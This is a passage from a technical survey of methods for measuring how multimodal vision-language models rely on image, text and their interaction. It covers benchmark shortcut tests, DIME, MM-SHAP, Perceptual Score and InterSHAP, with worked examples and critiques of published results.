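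Their "image-only" condition is not fully unimodal, because in their examples the question changes but the answer options, which are text, stay in place. A model that picks the option best matching the picture combines image and text, even though it ignores the question. The 41 points on MMBench therefore show that models can often do without the question, but not that they can do without cross-modal interaction.

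Each question in POPE is about whether an object is present in an image, and the questions about the same images include some with the answer "yes" and some with "no". This kind of design can make it impossible for an additive model to answer every question correctly. If every image and every question occurs with both answers, the question with the highest text score has the answer "no" for some image. An additive model that gets this pair right must also answer "no" to every other question about that image, because their text scores are no higher. At least one of those questions has the answer "yes", so the model must make at least one mistake.

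Larger and newer models still used the shortcuts. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, the 34-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller ones, but it was also more accurate when only the image or only the question was correct. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, beat the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 model by around ten points on MMBench, but their accuracy with a random question was also significantly higher. But on POPE, all of these models stayed near chance when only one input was correct.

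### Benchmarks without the image

Most recent work uses the simpler test of removing the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models from different companies only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. *MMGist* then removed every question that the models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. These made up 40.7% of the total.

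*DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports an even higher figure: models can answer over 70% of the questions in VQA 2.0 without the image. One example is "What color is the toilet?", which a model can answer by guessing "white". The figure pools the answers of 27 models, and an open-ended question counted if just one of them answered it correctly, so an individual model could score far lower. This may explain how the figure fits with the 30 points LXMERT lost on the same dataset.

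Other benchmarks depend much more on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 1–9% without it. *HumanVQA* (2026) falls in between, with models scoring 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. Adding the image raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna from 54.3% to 88.4%. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain comes from interaction between image and text, because an additive model can also gain from a second input.

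Removing the image from a multimodal model may also understate what text alone can achieve, which is why Hessel and Lee ask for the strongest possible unimodal models. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

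Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three frontier models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because keeping only questions that the models got wrong from the text raises the share whose wording points to a wrong answer. This may also partly explain why the ranking of models changed on two of the three benchmarks. The ranking hardly changed in Yuan and colleagues' larger comparison of 27 models, which used a less strict filter and also removed very easy and faulty questions.

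### Fusion and accuracy in recent models

A few recent papers come closer to testing whether fusion itself improves accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares networks that fuse modalities with ensembles of separately trained unimodal models. On one image-text benchmark, a fusion network reached 72.4% accuracy and beat the ensembles, but its text encoder alone reached 72.2%. The paper does not establish whether the network learned from both modalities or whether the image encoder only helped the text encoder train better. Projecting the network would show whether cross-modal interactions contributed to its accuracy.

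Outside vision and language, *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) examined four models that predict the survival of brain cancer patients. Cross-modal interactions made up only 3–5% of the models' output by a Shapley-based measure. The least accurate model had the largest share, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Interactions with a small share could still be useful, because a small change in a score can change a prediction.

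Sim and colleagues conclude in their survey that unimodal collapse is common in vision-language models and that text often dominates. They attribute this to biased datasets, to design choices that make models attend more to text, to training that matches whole images with whole captions instead of finer details, and to tasks that don't need both inputs. Much of their evidence comes from models of LXMERT's generation. They also define collapse broadly, as any case where a unimodal model comes close to a multimodal model's accuracy. I-CTX would qualify, since a text-only model scored 81.2 and the best multimodal model 81.5, although the multimodal model may still use the image. LXMERT's large accuracy losses on VQA 2.0 and GQA show that the same architecture can rely heavily on interactions when they improve accuracy on a dataset.

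Researchers have adopted part of the 2020 reporting advice. Madaan and colleagues recommend reporting image-only, text-only and random baselines alongside the main score. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish vision-language benchmark, tests models both without the image and without the question. Neither paper recommends an additive model or a projection, the two items on Hessel and Lee's list that show whether a model combines image and text or only uses each separately.

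## Which image regions and words lie behind each part of the split?

EMAP can show that a model needs its cross-modal interactions to answer a question, but not which image regions or words those interactions involve. Lyu and colleagues' method, DIME, identifies these regions and words by running LIME separately on the additive part of the model's logit and on the interaction part.

### Four explanations for one answer

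DIME explains a model's answer for a single image-text pair. It splits the answer's logit into an additive part and an interaction part, as EMAP does, and repeats the split for each of LIME's altered copies of the image. It then fits one linear model to the additive parts and another to the interaction parts, so each image region gets two weights. DIME repeats the procedure with the words of the text, which gives four explanations in total, one additive and one interaction explanation for each modality.

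The earlier example with two questions and two photographs can show what the weights mean. The pair to explain is the question "What is the table made of?" and the photograph of a glass table with a wine glass on it. Suppose that hiding the table lowers the logit of "glass" only under this question, while hiding the wine glass lowers it by 1 under both questions:

| Photograph | Logit, "made of?" | Logit, "what is on it?" | Additive part, "made of?" | Interaction, "made of?" |
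|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Table hidden | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wine glass hidden | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The wine glass affects only the additive part, because it pushes the model towards "glass" whatever the question is. The table affects both parts.

Suppose hiding a region lowers the logit by d under the current question and by an average of m over all N questions. The additive part falls by m + (d − m)/N, and the interaction falls by (1 − 1/N)(d − m). With many questions, these are close to m and d − m. A region's additive weight is therefore roughly its average effect over all questions, and its interaction weight is roughly how much more it matters under this question than on average. The two weights add up to the region's plain LIME weight, provided LIME keeps every region in its fit.

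A region that supports the answer under this question, but less than it does on average, therefore gets a negative interaction weight. So a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that the region counts against the answer.

### Storing the table

Computing the split from scratch takes N² model runs, and LIME needs it again for each of its S altered copies. Lyu and colleagues avoid most of this work by running the model once on all N² pairings and storing the logits. Hiding part of one image changes only the N logits that involve that image, so DIME runs the model on each altered copy with all N texts, replaces the old logits with the new ones, and recomputes the averages.

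With 100 image-text pairs and 1,000 altered copies, explaining one image from scratch would take 10 million model runs. With the stored table, it takes 100,000, plus 10,000 to build the table, which can be reused for all 100 pairs. Explaining the text takes another 100,000. DIME still requires a lot of compute, because it needs 100 runs for every altered copy, while plain LIME needs one.

### A test with a known answer

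Nobody knows the correct explanation for a model like LXMERT, so Lyu and colleagues first built a task with a known one. They drew two vectors of ten random numbers, one for each modality. The label was the sign of the sum of all twenty numbers (the additive part) plus the dot product of the two vectors (the interaction). A small neural network learned the task with 97.3% accuracy.

The correct additive weight for each number is the number itself, and the correct interaction weight is its product with the matching number in the other vector. Lyu and colleagues compared the explanations with these values on 1,000 test examples:

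| Explanation | Correlation with the number itself | Correlation with the product |
|---|---|---|
| DIME additive, first vector | 0.982 | −0.001 |
| DIME additive, second vector | 0.979 | −0.003 |
| DIME interaction, first vector | 0.027 | 0.960 |
| DIME interaction, second vector | −0.003 | 0.947 |
| Plain LIME, first vector | 0.700 | 0.627 |
| Plain LIME, second vector | 0.675 | 0.654 |

DIME separates the two parts almost perfectly. As Lyu and colleagues conclude, plain LIME cannot explain either part accurately, but its scores are close to the best it could achieve. Removing a number changes the total by the number plus the product. The number and the product have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so even a perfect measurement of their sum would correlate with each at about 0.71.

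The task also suits DIME unusually well. The two vectors are independent and their numbers average zero, so the dot product also averages zero and DIME assigns all of it to the interaction. If the numbers in the second vector averaged 1 instead, the correct additive weight for each number in the first vector would be twice that number, even though the rule for the label would be the same. With real images and questions, the split depends on the reference distribution in the same way, and there is no known correct split to check it against.

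### Swapping the question

The next test used two models trained on images and text, LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and MDETR on CLEVR. CLEVR is a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple 3D shapes, with questions about their attributes, positions and number. For 100 examples from each dataset, Lyu and colleagues explained the correct answer, swapped the question for another about the same image, and explained the same answer again. They measured the change in the image weights with cosine distance, which is 0 if the two sets are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

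| Image explanation | MDETR on CLEVR | LXMERT on VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.295 | 0.808 |

The tiny distances for the additive explanations follow almost entirely from the definition, though Lyu and colleagues take this result as evidence that DIME disentangles complex models correctly. The image term is an average over all N questions, and explaining a different question does not change that average. By the formula above, the swap changes a region's additive weight by only 1/N of the difference between its effects under the two questions. Even an untrained model should pass this test. The result suggests that N was large enough and that LIME's random sampling added little noise to the average, but it is weak evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

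The larger distances for the interaction explanations were less predictable, since a purely additive model would have no interaction to explain. But noise in LIME's weights would also increase them. Running DIME twice with the same question would be an obvious control, but Lyu and colleagues don't report one. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, did rerun DIME on identical inputs. The rankings of regions and words from different runs had a correlation of 0.92 for CLIP but only 0.55 for LXMERT. They used different settings and a single ranking for both modalities, so the 0.55 doesn't carry over directly to Lyu and colleagues' results, but some of the 0.808 for LXMERT may be noise.

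### Which part dominates?

The size of the weights can indicate how much a model relies on interactions. Lyu and colleagues averaged the five largest weights in each explanation over 100 CLEVR examples. For the image, the interaction weights averaged 1.63, more than four times the additive weights. For the text, the interaction weights averaged 3.81, and the additive weights were about 60% as large. MDETR answers 99.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, and the questions require both inputs, so a large interaction is expected. The question alone determines the type of answer, such as a number or yes/no, which may explain the sizeable additive weights for text.

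Lyu and colleagues tested whether people could use DIME to tell what had driven individual answers. Five annotators with some background in machine learning looked at 52 of LXMERT's predictions on VQA 2.0, first with plain LIME explanations and then with DIME's. For each prediction, they judged whether the text alone, the image alone, the interaction, or a mixture of unimodal contributions and interaction was mainly responsible.

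Average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither number measures whether the annotators were right. Five people who all pick the most strongly colored of the same four pictures will agree even if the pictures misrepresent the model. The annotators also always saw DIME second, when they already knew the example, and they chose among categories that DIME displays separately and LIME doesn't.

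### What LXMERT gets right and wrong

In another study, annotators used DIME to judge whether LXMERT had found the parts of the image needed to answer the question. They mostly relied on the interaction explanation for the image. Out of 140 examples, they could classify 118, or 84%. The published counts contain an error:

| LXMERT's answer | Found fully | Found partly | Not found | Published total | Actual sum |
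|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 26 | 22 | 87 | 107 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 9 | 12 | 31 | 31 |
| All | 69 | 35 | 34 | 118 | 138 |

Lyu and colleagues write that LXMERT fully identified the right regions half of the time, citing 69 of 118 cases (58%). However, the three counts for correct answers sum to 20 more than they should. The total of 118 is probably right, because it matches the 84% given in the text. If the 59 correct answers with fully identified regions should be 39, the overall share falls to 49 of 118, or 42%. If the error is in one of the other two counts, the share stays at 58%. "Half" is therefore only a rough figure.

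LXMERT found the right regions more often when its answer was correct, whichever count is wrong, but the gap may be small. With the lower count, it found them fully for 45% of correct answers and 32% of incorrect ones. Only 31 answers were incorrect, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals. In eight of the 118 cases, the interaction explanation highlighted the wrong object, one that had the same property as the right one. One question was about a dog's paws, and the explanation highlighted a nearby cat that was also white. An accuracy score would count these answers as correct.

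Other cases suggest heavy reliance on the text. The word "car" in a question pushed LXMERT towards "street" even when the model found no street in the picture. In another, the interaction explanation correctly identified a bat, but the additive text contribution was stronger and the model answered "glove".

Some of these interpretations are stronger than the weights justify. In a picture of a hydrant, the red tip had a negative interaction weight for the answer "silver and red". Lyu and colleagues infer that LXMERT did not treat the tip as part of the hydrant. But the weight would also be negative if the tip supported that answer under this question, but less than under the average question. The plain LIME weight would help distinguish these explanations.

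### Later tests and successors

*MultiViz* (2022), a toolkit for interpreting multimodal models, includes DIME as one of its methods for cross-modal interactions. *LEMON* contains the most direct independent test of DIME. Qin and colleagues compared DIME on VQA 2.0 with MM-SHAP, a Shapley-based method, and with their own method, also called LEMON. They removed image regions and words in the order each method ranked them and measured how far the model's output fell. A larger fall gives a higher deletion score.

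| Method | Deletion score, CLIP | Deletion score, LXMERT | Seconds per explanation, CLIP | Seconds per explanation, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 1.28 | 1.41 | 61 | 43 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.99 | 10 | 31 |
| LEMON | 1.10 | 1.37 | 8 | 21 |

DIME had the best average score on both models. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the question-swap test, because the score depends on how the model's output changes when the highlighted parts are removed. However, DIME's lead over LEMON on CLIP is small compared with the variation between examples, and it needed about 67 times as many model runs as LEMON on CLIP and 51 times as many on LXMERT. The test also used a single ranking of regions and words for each method, so it does not show whether DIME assigned their effects to the correct part of the split.

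LEMON is faster partly because it does not separate unimodal contributions from cross-modal interactions. It fits one linear model to all regions and words together, with a penalty that can remove an entire modality. This gives a weight for each modality and for each region and word, but the model has no interaction term.

For newer models that generate text, *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced EAGLE, a method that ranks the image regions behind one or more generated tokens. At each step it adds the region that does most to make the tokens likely when the model is given only the chosen regions, and unlikely when it is given only the rest. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 trials, and on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL an explanation took about 220 seconds for a question and 436 for a caption. EAGLE also measures how much a token's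 probability varies as regions are added. If it hardly varies, the token probably comes from the language model's expectations about text.

EAGLE shows a user whether the image mattered. But Chen and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, so EAGLE, like plain LIME, cannot separate a region's additive effect from its interaction with the question. DIME is designed to separate the two, but its published tests are on older models such as LXMERT and CLIP.

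### Limits

DIME inherits LIME's weaknesses. One is that the linear fit may miss an effect that depends on two regions together, such as when a bottle matters only if the table is also visible. Another is that the weights can change between runs, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes.

DIME's altered inputs are also unusual in two ways, because it hides parts of an image and then pairs what is left with questions about other images. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites DIME as an example of separating a scan's influence from that of the clinical history, but warns that implausible alterations can create cases unlike anything in the training data. It does not treat such methods as clinically established.

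DIME also needs a continuous score for every answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that returns only its chosen answer, giving that answer a logit of 1 and all others −1. Hiding parts of the input rarely changed the answer, so LIME often had no variation in the scores to fit. A commercial model that returns only text would have the same problem.

With three modalities, such as video, sound and text, the stored table grows from N² to N³ entries, or from 10,000 to a million for 100 examples. The interaction would also have to be divided into three pairwise interactions and one among all three modalities. Even with two modalities, DIME explains the interaction separately for the image and for the text. It may highlight the table in the photograph and the word "table" in the question, but it doesn't measure whether those two interact. *MultiSHAP* (2025) addresses this by scoring every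 pair of an image patch and a word.

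## How much does a prediction depend on each modality, and how much on both together?

DIME gives a weight to every image region and word. Many researchers want a simpler measure, with one number for how much a model relies on the image and another for how much it relies on the text. They have computed these numbers from drops in accuracy, Shapley values and a model's internal vectors. The results can differ for the same model, and most of them do not show the cross-modal interaction.

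### Swapping one modality

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) replaces one modality with the same modality from a random test example. The image's score is the model's normal accuracy minus its accuracy with random images. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT answered 69.0% of questions correctly with the original inputs, 36.5% with random images and 27.4% with random questions. Its scores are 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the question. To compare models, Gat and colleagues divide these scores by the model's normal accuracy. To compare tasks, they divide by 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

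The two scores add up to 74.1, which is more than LXMERT's accuracy. An answer that goes wrong when either input is swapped counts towards both scores, so the scores aren't shares of a whole.

The score can expose a shortcut. CSS was the leading model on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which answer frequencies differ between training and test. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 83.1%, and still 82.5% with random images. Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS's extra training examples had mainly shifted its answer frequencies towards those of the test set. They gave an older model, LMH, the same shifted answers without changing any image or question. LMH's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS's 57.9%.

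As a measure of reliance, the Perceptual Score has the same weaknesses on wrong answers and mismatched captions as the accuracy differences described earlier. The score can even be negative if the image misled the model into a wrong answer, because a random image may restore the right one. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swaps between examples with the same label push the score in the opposite direction from swaps between examples with different labels, so their effects can cancel. The result also depends on what replaces the missing input. LXMERT scored 27% with a random question, but Parcalabescu and Frank report only 8% with the question deleted.

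### Shapley values and MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that works whether or not the answer is correct. They used the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine the players joining a game one at a time. A player's Shapley value is the amount the payoff changes when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. For player i among n players, it is

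φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other players, and |S| is the number of players in S. The players' values add up to the payoff with everyone present minus the payoff with nobody. A player who never changes the payoff has a value of zero.

When the players are whole modalities, the payoff is typically predictive performance, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026). In MM-SHAP, the players are individual words and image patches, and the payoff is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches a photograph. MM-SHAP takes four steps:

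1. Mask random subsets of the words and patches, and record the output for each.
2. Estimate a Shapley value for every word and patch.
3. Add up the absolute values for the text, and separately for the image.
4. Divide each sum by the total of the two.

The exact calculation would need 2^p model runs for p words and patches, or about a trillion for a typical caption and photograph with 40 parts in total. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2p + 1 subsets, which takes 81 runs for the same example. They use absolute values so that words that lower the output also count as words the model uses.

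The tests used models from 2019 to 2021 and VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each photograph with a correct caption and a "foil" in which one phrase is wrong. For the correct captions, the text share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF, a model with both separate encoders and cross-modal layers. Different models leaned towards different modalities, whereas earlier studies had found that all the models they tested leaned towards the same one.

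A model's text share can stay nearly the same when its accuracy drops. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% on ordinary counting captions to 42.6% on ones designed to defeat a preference for small numbers, while its text share barely changed (47.3% and 46.4%). But the share can vary with the captions. For the same task, LXMERT's text share was 35.5% when photographs had their own captions and 62.8% when they had random captions.

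### The dispute over LXMERT

Gat and colleagues concluded that LXMERT relies more on text than on images. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott had reported the opposite in 2021. They found that removing parts of the image hurt the model's prediction of masked words more than removing text hurt its prediction of masked image regions. Parcalabescu and Frank agreed with Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, citing the text share of 41.9%.

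That figure comes from caption matching on VALSE, however, while the Perceptual Score comes from question answering. On question answering, the two methods are closer than the dispute suggests:

| Measure | Task | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Score | VQA 2.0 | 32.5 points | 41.6 points |
| MM-SHAP | VQA 2.0 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| MM-SHAP | GQA | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| MM-SHAP | VALSE captions | 58.1% | 41.9% |

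The two Perceptual Scores are not shares, but if we rescale them to sum to 100%, text gets 56%, less than five points above its MM-SHAP share on the same dataset. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about which task should represent the model. The rest may arise because Perceptual Score measures correct answers lost when inputs are swapped, while MM-SHAP measures changes in output when inputs are masked.

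### Text shares in generative models

A model that writes several words has a separate output for each. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) therefore computes Shapley values for every generated token, scales them so that their absolute values sum to one, and averages them over the tokens. The paper tests four 7-billion-parameter models released between October 2023 and August 2024, using 100 examples per dataset. On VQA, the text share was 85% to 97% when the models gave an answer.

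The text share was lower when the models explained their answers. For BakLLaVA it fell from 87% to 63%, but for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, only from 85% to 83%. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why models rely more on the image when explaining answers they reached largely without it. Part of the shift could come from averaging effects across generated tokens. If a word raises the probability of one token and lowers that of the next, its effects can average out to zero, and this can happen more often in a long explanation than in a one-word answer. If text effects change sign more often than image effects, the text share falls even though the model uses the text as much as before.

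The same paper applies CC-SHAP, which tests whether a model uses the same inputs for its answer as for its explanation. CC-SHAP lists the average contribution of every input token in each case and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On VQA, it was 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.22 for BakLLaVA and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. An explanation with a high score can still be false, because the score only measures whether the model drew on the same inputs both times.

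Later work suggests caution about very high text shares. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but neither of two existing attribution methods ranked any image patch among the ten most important tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters and punctuation. The paper's own method, VTRACE, calculates Shapley values with the image and the text as the only two players, which takes four model runs: nothing masked, the image masked, the text masked, and both masked. It then rescales the patch and text token scores so that the totals for image and text match these values. On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the original response faster with VTRACE than with seven other methods. VTRACE also traces influence through the model's written reasoning, so the rescaling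 accounts for only part of this result.

### What a share hides

Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither input, 0.2 with only the text, 0.1 with only the image, and 0.9 with both. Adding the text first raises the output by 0.2, while adding it after the image raises the output by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The text's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.5. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

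The output is 0.2 with the text alone, 0.1 with the image alone and 0.9 with both, so the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, or two thirds of the full output. As Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Modality Decides?*, Shapley values give half of the interaction to each modality, so the text gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the image gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. As with the earlier toy models that received one cue from each input, an additive model, in which each input contributes that much on its own, could have the same Shapley values.

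CLIP's balanced share on VALSE is therefore hard to interpret. If masking either input reduced its score to zero, the whole score would come from interaction, and dividing it between the two modalities would give each half.

Another problem with MM-SHAP is that each modality's share depends on how the image is divided into patches, because the method adds up absolute values. Suppose one image patch has a value of +0.5 and the text has a total of 0.5, so each modality's share is 50%. If the patch is split into two with values of +1.0 and −0.5, their sum is still +0.5, but their absolute values add up to 1.5, and the image's share rises to 75%. Parcalabescu and Frank choose the number of patches to match the length of the text, which makes the division consistent but doesn't stop it from affecting the share.

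Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, show how much the unit of counting can matter. They computed Shapley values for six video-language models, treating each frame and each word as a player. For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos with multiple-choice questions, they summarized the same values in two ways and also masked each input:

| Input | Share of total | Share of average per frame or word | Accuracy lost when masked |
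|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.30 | 0.14 | 26 points |
| Question | 0.14 | 0.40 | 6 points |
| Answer options | 0.56 | 0.46 | 48 points |

The video matters twice as much as the question when measured by the total, but only about a third as much when measured by the average, because the model received up to 180 frames and each had a small effect. The accuracy losses also suggest that the video matters more, at 26 points for the video and 6 for the question. They come from only 50 questions, but the gap is large. Pollard and Wray describe frames as consistently undervalued compared with text, which is true of single frames but not of this video as a whole.

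The strongest evidence against MM-SHAP comes from models whose reliance on each modality is known in advance. Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of colored digits with short text records, choosing the two independently. On top of Google's Gemma 3 model, they trained one classifier to report what was in the picture and another to report what was in the text. For the image classifier, MM-SHAP gave the image a 45% share and ranked it first for 28% of inputs. For the text classifier, it gave the text a 65% share and ranked it first for 97% of inputs. Text therefore received the larger share in both cases, possibly because many text tokens each have a small effect and MM-SHAP uses absolute values, which keep these effects from canceling.

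### InterSHAP

The Shapley interaction index separates out the part that Shapley values divide. For two players i and j, it starts with the extra effect of having both:

f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

It then averages this over all subsets S of the other players, with weights like those in the Shapley value. The players can be whole modalities, or words and patches, which gives maps of token-by-patch interactions. If image and text are the only players, S is always empty, so the index equals the mixed difference used earlier, with masked inputs as the reference pair. In the example, the index is 0.6.

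Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (2025), turned the index into a score called InterSHAP. They arrange the results in a square table with a row and a column for each modality. Each interaction appears twice, so each copy gets half of it. The diagonal contains what remains of each modality's Shapley value after its halves of the interactions are subtracted:

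| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Image | 0.3 | 0.1 |

InterSHAP is the sum of the off-diagonal entries divided by the sum of all entries, using absolute values. Here it is 0.6/0.9, or 67%. InterSHAP treats each whole modality as a player, so cutting the image into more patches does not change the result.

To score a dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each entry over all examples before taking absolute values. An interaction of +0.6 in half the examples and −0.6 in the other half therefore counts as zero. They chose this order to keep opposing effects from inflating the score. A local version takes absolute values for each example first, so it would count both halves.

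InterSHAP was tested on four synthetic datasets in which each modality was a list of about 100 numbers. In three of them, the label depended on one modality alone, on an exclusive-or of both, or on information present in both. In the fourth, the label was random. The table gives the results for a small neural network. "EMAP gap" is the performance lost under EMAP's projection, and PID and SHAPE are other measures of interaction.

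| Score | One modality | Exclusive-or | Same information in both | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| PID synergy | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| EMAP gap | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

InterSHAP is close to the correct value in the two cases with a clear answer, 0% and 100%. On random labels, InterSHAP measures a large interaction, while the EMAP gap is almost zero. Both results can be right, because the network combined its inputs but this couldn't improve its predictions of random labels. The EMAP gap misses the interaction because it compares performance. The interaction terms that EMAP removes from the logits would still show it.

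InterSHAP also works with more than two modalities, though not as well. On the exclusive-or data, the score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the data, because two of the modalities can be enough to determine the label, and to the networks, which learned the task less well with more modalities. They could not rule out a fault in InterSHAP itself.

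InterSHAP can fall below 100% even when a model's entire output is interaction. This is the case for a model that outputs 1 if all of its modalities are present and 0 otherwise. With two modalities, InterSHAP is 100%. With three, each modality has a Shapley value of 1/3, and each off-diagonal entry is 1/4. Subtracting two such entries from 1/3 leaves −1/6 for each diagonal entry. The off-diagonal entries sum to 1.5 and the absolute diagonal entries to 0.5, so InterSHAP is 75%. With four modalities it is 67%. The score falls because the index measures interactions between pairs and counts an interaction among three modalities once for every pair. The diagonal entries offset this overcounting with negative contributions that don't exist in the model.

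The medical tests used tables of measurements rather than images and text. One dataset contained RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, and the task was to identify each cell's type. InterSHAP was 1.9% for a network that merged the two inputs at the start and 0.4% for one that merged them at the end. But for one rare type, the precursors of B cells, the model's average probability rose 0.52 above its baseline, and the interaction supplied about 0.45 of that rise. The dataset has only 97 of these cells, so they had almost no effect on the overall score.

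The other dataset, MIMIC-III, contains intensive-care records. For predicting a group of diagnoses, InterSHAP measured cross-modal interactions of 1.2% in a simple model and 6.8% in a more elaborate one. For predicting death, the figures were 11.0% and 12.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Modality-level scores in 2026

InterSHAP did much better than MM-SHAP in the test with digits and text records. Hasić and colleagues report that it attributed 91% to the image for the image classifier and 92% to the text for the text classifier, and that both InterSHAP and their own method, CMA, ranked the correct modality first every time. CMA divides the output into image, text and interaction in the same way as the two-modality example above, but its reference is an edited image and text instead of blanks. It generates these for each input so that together they change the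 model's prediction. This avoids some of the distortion that masked inputs can cause, but takes 45 to 71 seconds per input.

CMA needs only the probabilities of the answer options, so Hasić and colleagues could apply it to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. They used 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a written description and five possible answers:

| Length of description | Image | Text | Interaction |
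|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The text's share was larger for longer descriptions. The interaction accounted for 28% to 38% in every group, which a two-way split would have divided between image and text. With about 16 cases per group, the differences in the interaction column may well be due to chance.

Which modality contributes most also depends on the task. *Lluna* (2026) computes exact Shapley values and pair interactions for a model that can take several modalities. Text contributed most on three of the tasks, while audio, vision or clinical data contributed most on others. According to the paper, these values describe how one trained model uses its inputs. A model retrained without a modality might learn to compensate for its absence.

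### Contributions inside the model

All of these methods change the input and observe the output. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, instead measure information in a model's internal vectors. They cluster the text, image and output vectors, then use partial information decomposition to estimate how much information about the output cluster is unique to the text, unique to the image, shared by both, or available only from the two together. The text's contribution is its unique information divided by the sum of the text's and the image's unique information.

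On VQA, this gave text a share of 53.6% for PaliGemma2, 55.5% for BLIP, 59.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 60.9% for SmolVLM. On the same dataset, MM-SHAP gave text 87% for BakLLaVA, which has the LLaVA-1.5 architecture with a different language model. The two scores measure very different things, so the figures don't contradict each other, but it would be a mistake to quote either as the definitive text share for this kind of model.

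Amit and colleagues' decomposition estimates both modality-specific and interactional effects, but their final score uses only the amounts unique to each modality, although they present it as covering both effects. In one of their tests, the output was either the sum or the product of two independent random numbers. The score was about 50% for each input in both cases, so it could not distinguish an additive model from an interactive one. For a pure exclusive-or, both unique amounts are zero and the score is undefined.

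Their tests with damaged inputs also cast doubt on this score. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's contribution only from 57.4% to 52.3%, and adding noise to the image raised the image's contribution from 42.6% to 44.9%. A modality can evidently keep a large share after losing most of its useful content.

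## Which word interacts with which part of the image?

InterSHAP measures how much image and text interact, but not whether the word "table" interacts with the table in the photograph or with the bottle on it. Showing this requires a map with one value for every pair of a word and an image region.

Ordinary heatmaps, which score one word or region at a time, cannot provide this. Suppose a caption names a cat and a ball, and the photograph contains both. Model A adds 1 to its score if the word "cat" and the cat are both present, and another 1 if the word "ball" and the ball are. Model B makes the wrong matches, pairing "cat" with the ball and "ball" with the cat:

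| Parts removed | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Any single word or region | 1 | 1 |
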